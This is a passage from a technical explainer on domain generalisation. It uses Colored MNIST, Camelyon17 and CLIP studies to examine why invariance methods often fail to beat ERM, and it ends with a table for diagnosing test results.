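In the first row, ERM nearly matches the shape rule in two domains and is wrong 90% of the time in the third. The two good results do not show that ERM avoids unreliable features in general. When the domain with 90% agreement is held out, the training domains have agreement rates of 80% and 10%, or 45% on average. Colour is a worse guide than shape in the pooled training data, so minimising the average training error favours shape. Only holding out the reversed domain tests whether a method can reject a feature that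 was useful in every training domain.

IRM's accuracy on the reversed domain rises from 10.1% to 65.2% with oracle selection. Some of its settings therefore led to a model that relied mainly on shape, but the training domains gave no reason to choose those settings.

Leave-one-domain-out validation does badly for another reason. With two training domains, each trial model is trained on only one, so a method that compares domains has nothing to compare. If the agreement rates in these domains are 80% and 10%, a model that learns to predict from colour in one is right only 10% or 20% of the time in the other. A model that has learned nothing scores 50%, so the rule favours settings with which the network hardly learns. This probably explains the results near 50%.

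*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) tested the effect of adding a fourth domain to Colored MNIST. When colour agreed with the label 70% of the time in the added domain, accuracy on the worst domain remained far below the median. When the added domain reversed the relation, with about 20% agreement, worst-domain accuracy came much closer to the median. The pooled agreement rates explain the difference. When the original reversed domain is held out, colour agrees with the label on average 80% of the time across the three training domains in the first case, compared with 75% for shape, but only about 63% in the second. Adding a training domain with the opposite relation can therefore remove the problem without any special method.

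### Locating the failure

An accuracy of 10% does not show whether the representation lacks the right information or the classifier fails to use it. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022), Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues distinguish these cases using four error rates.

1. The model's error in the training domains.
2. The lowest error in the unseen domain that a new classifier can reach with the same features, if one fits it to labelled data from that domain.
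3. The error in the unseen domain of the best single classifier for all domains together, again with the same features.
4. The model's actual error in the unseen domain.

The actual error is the sum of the first error and the three increases between steps. A large second error means the features do not separate the classes in the unseen domain. A large increase at the third step means the features are informative but mean different things in different domains. If most of the increase comes at the fourth step, a good common classifier exists but training did not find it.

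We can calculate these errors for two models of Colored MNIST that both predict from colour. One model's representation contains shape and colour, and the other's contains only colour.

| Error | Shape and colour | Colour only |
|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 15% | 15% |
| Best classifier for the unseen domain | 10% | 10% |
| Best common classifier, in the unseen domain | 25% | 90% |
| Actual classifier, in the unseen domain | 90% | 90% |

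The largest increase with both features is 65 points at the last step, which a better classifier could fix. With colour alone, the third step adds 80 points because no single classifier can work in all three domains.

Galstyan and colleagues also measure how much better than guessing a classifier can recognise the domain from the features. To test marginal invariance, they do this for the training domains alone and for the training and unseen domains together. To test class-conditional invariance, they do it among examples with the same label. Their domain classifiers have the same form as the label classifier, so they detect only differences that the label classifier could use.

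They applied these measurements to two datasets. The first is a different version of Colored MNIST, with five domains and three digits. Each domain assigns its own random colour to each digit, so colour identifies the digit perfectly within a domain, but the pairings don't carry over to other domains. All methods, including ERM, produced features that matched across the training domains, but the features of unseen domains could still be told apart from those of the training domains. Error on unseen domains was usually above 80%, worse than the 67% expected from guessing among three equally common digits. Each domain's features still separated the digits, so the failure came from the last two steps. Presumably the networks had learned which colours stood for which digit in each training domain.

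The one exception was a method that penalises statistical dependence between features and domain, as measured by HSIC. With a suitable penalty strength, the features matched across all domains and the error fell to 9% in both training and unseen domains. A stronger penalty destroyed useful information and raised the training error as well. On this dataset, models whose features differed more between training and unseen domains tended to make more errors (correlation 0.4 to 0.5).

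The second dataset was Camelyon17, the tissue images from five hospitals. The domains became harder to tell apart during training even with ERM, but matching features across domains was not associated with lower error. The main problem was that the features separated tumour from healthy tissue less well in the unseen hospitals.

Galstyan and colleagues therefore tried features that training could not change. They took a network that had learned from ordinary photographs without labels, using a method called BYOL, and trained only a linear classifier on its features.

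| Model | Error, validation hospital | Error, test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, whole network trained from random weights | 16.4% | 28.7% |
| ERM, fixed BYOL features | 9.7% | 7.0% |
| IRM, fixed BYOL features | 14.7% | 8.1% |

The fixed features did much better, although the hospital was clearly identifiable from them. But they also came from a different network with added pretraining, so the comparison does not show that matching the features caused the higher error. Galstyan and colleagues acknowledge that the causal link is unclear. Training the whole BYOL network on the same images would help separate the explanations.

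Their results also show a limit of selecting models on a separate validation domain. On their Colored MNIST, the correlation between accuracy on validation and test domains ranged from 0.31 to 0.98, depending on the method. On Camelyon17, there was almost no correlation, so a model's accuracy in one new hospital barely predicted its accuracy in another.

### Why this does not refute the need for invariance

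Galstyan and colleagues conclude that domain-invariant representations are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for generalisation. Their conclusion is about whether the distributions of features match across domains. It is therefore compatible with the flipping argument, which is about the relation between inputs and labels and showed that some regularity must connect the labels in training and unseen domains.

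A representation can contain domain-specific information and still support a classifier that works in every domain. Suppose each hospital stains its tissue a different shade, and tumour cells have larger nuclei everywhere. A representation that contains both shade and nucleus size identifies the hospital perfectly, so it fails every test of whether its distribution matches across hospitals. A classifier that uses only the size still works in all hospitals because the relation between size and tumour is stable.

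The fixed BYOL features may be a case of this kind. A single linear classifier was right more than 90% of the time in both unseen hospitals. If tumour and healthy tissue are equally common there, the classifier's answer is a feature that satisfies hypothesis invariance in those hospitals, by the earlier argument about rules that beat chance. Galstyan and colleagues start by assuming that the domains share some invariant properties or mechanisms.

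Matching distributions are not sufficient either, as the wrong alignment in the interval example showed. Galstyan and colleagues prove that a stronger condition is sufficient. If a model's features are class-conditionally invariant across all domains and it makes no training errors, it makes no errors in the unseen domains. They assume that label frequencies are equal across domains, which together with the invariance makes the joint distribution of features and labels the same in every domain. But a learner can check the invariance only in its training domains.

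### Tests with large pretrained models

DomainBed's networks start from weights pretrained on other images. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the definition of domain generalisation does not specify which pretrained weights are allowed, so information about the test domain may leak into the model through them. The concern is greater for models such as CLIP, whose training images come from across the web.

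In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labelled thousands of images by hand and trained classifiers to tell natural images from renditions, such as sketches and paintings. They found that renditions made up at least 7.9% of LAION-200M, a web collection with duplicates removed, or about 16 million images. The share was at least 0.4% in ImageNet, the usual pretraining dataset before CLIP. Removing images that closely resembled those in the test sets did not make renditions an unseen domain, because they still made up at least 6.4% of the remaining collection.

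They then trained CLIP on 57 million natural images only, and it did noticeably worse on renditions than the original model. Much of the original model's success with sketches and paintings therefore came from having seen such pictures, so sketches are not an unseen domain for it by the definition used here. This does not matter to someone who wants to classify sketches, but the original model's success with them is weak evidence of how it would do on a domain that the web images do not cover.

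Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, tested methods that start from a CLIP model on five DomainBed datasets. Before any further training, they measured how closely the model's features for each image matched its features for a caption with the correct label, such as "a photo of a dog". This alignment score predicted accuracy after training much better than the image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the pretraining data. They removed the test images with the lowest scores, which were often mislabelled, and those with the highest, which often contained the label as text. They then used the score to divide the remaining images into well-aligned and poorly aligned ones.

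| Method | All images | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 65.0% | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| MPA, which averages weights during training | 73.6% | 79.8% | 53.0% |
| MIRO, which stays close to the pretrained features | 75.0% | 81.7% | 52.4% |
| CLIPood, which does both | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
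| Training that includes the test domain | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

CORAL, the only method here that matches features across domains, did no better than ERM. Both did worse than the original CLIP model, so training on the other domains had destroyed useful knowledge. The methods that clearly beat ERM all either average weights or preserve pretrained features. Teterwak and colleagues used the settings each method's creators recommended without tuning them, so a better-tuned ERM might have fallen less far below CLIP.

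They conclude that current methods mostly exploit what the model learned in pretraining. The low accuracy on poorly aligned images only partly supports this, because these images are also harder. Objects in them tend to be smaller, and even training that included the test domain reached only 75.8% on them. But the gap between CLIPood and that upper reference grows from 6.3 points on well-aligned images to 18.7 on poorly aligned ones, so difficulty alone does not explain the low accuracy. Poor alignment also does not prove that pretraining lacked such images, since the model may have been trained on them without learning them well.

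Later work has not established that invariance methods beat ERM in general. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* reports that alignment, invariant prediction and augmentation still do not beat ERM consistently, while ensembles, which combine several models or average their weights, do, and by a large margin. It argues that alignment can discard information about the invariant features, whereas ensembles help to preserve it. The paper proposes a method that combines alignment with measures to preserve this information, and reports that this method outperforms the alternatives in all its experiments.

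Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples*, also report gains on five benchmarks. Their method encourages class-conditional invariance by drawing together the features of same-class images from different domains. However, it also uses stronger augmentation and keeps the features close to those of a pretrained model, which already connects images of the same class across training and unseen domains. The overall gain therefore cannot be attributed to invariance alone.

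The largest reported gains come from data built to contain spurious correlations. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) outperformed ERM by 38.9 percentage points on Waterbirds and 6.6 on Colored MNIST. Its method had access to a few unlabelled images from the new domain, so this is domain adaptation rather than domain generalisation. Some other adaptation methods did worse than ERM, and the paper attributes the weak results of the classical ones to matching marginal distributions.

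Researchers are also extending comparisons to models that combine several kinds of input, such as images and sound. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that compares nine methods on six datasets, with the networks, data splits and selection rules held fixed. It also includes tests with corrupted or missing inputs.

### Benchmarks that cannot reveal reliance on spurious features

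ERM's strong results may also reflect what the benchmarks test. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in six of DomainBed's seven datasets, the domain changes the images but probably not the correct label of a given image. Zhu and colleagues give a similar explanation for ERM's strength on image benchmarks.

On many benchmarks, models with higher accuracy in the training distribution also have higher accuracy in new domains, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. One would expect the opposite if models gained their training accuracy from features that fail in new domains. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that such benchmarks contain no harmful change in spurious correlations, so they cannot test whether a model relies on those correlations.

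A calculation with Colored MNIST shows when the pattern appears. Suppose several models differ only in how often they predict from colour when it conflicts with shape. The last three columns give their accuracy in new domains that differ in how often colour agrees with the label.

| Conflicts in which the model follows colour | Training accuracy | 80% agreement | 70% agreement | 10% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
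| None | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Half | 80% | 77.5% | 72.5% | 42.5% |
| All | 85% | 80% | 70% | 10% |

If colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in the new domain, the model that relies most on colour is still the most accurate there, as it was in training, even though colour has become less reliable. The ranking reverses only when colour's agreement with the label falls below shape's, which is 75%. This fits the condition Salaudeen et al. gave in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* that a useful test needs spurious correlations that reverse or become sufficiently weak.

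An average over images can hide a reversal in a small group of them, just as an average over domains can hide a reversal in one domain. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a method called OODSelect to look for such groups in widely used benchmarks. They found coherent subsets in which higher training accuracy no longer went with higher accuracy on the new data.

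If reversals are rare, a benchmark without them is realistic and tests average performance fairly, and ERM may be the right choice. But such a benchmark cannot show that a model ignores spurious features, which matters if people will use the model where those features may fail. The subsets found by OODSelect suggest that harmful correlations are more common than overall averages indicate.

### Diagnosing a test result

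Several of these checks need labelled data from the held-out domain. Anyone who uses the results to improve the model needs another domain for the final test.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The average is acceptable, but accuracy in one domain is below chance | The model follows a feature whose relation to the label has reversed | Add a training domain with the reversed relation and see whether the gap closes |
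| Error is high even in the training domains | The invariance penalty is too strong | Reduce the penalty and see whether training error falls |
| Training error is low, but error in the held-out domain is high | The features have lost information about the label | Fit a new classifier to labelled features from the held-out domain; its error stays high |
| The same symptom, but a new classifier works well there | The features mean different things in different domains, or training chose the wrong classifier | Fit one classifier to all domains; if it works in the held-out domain, the original classifier was at fault |
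| Oracle selection gives a much better result than training-domain validation | The method can find a suitable model, but the selection rule rejects it | Compare the chosen settings and their accuracy in each domain |
| Accuracy rises sharply with a large pretrained model | Pretraining already covered the held-out domain | Test the model before further training, and search the pretraining data for similar domains |
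| Higher training accuracy always goes with higher accuracy in the held-out domain | The test contains no harmful change in spurious features | Test separately on images where the suspected feature points to the wrong label |
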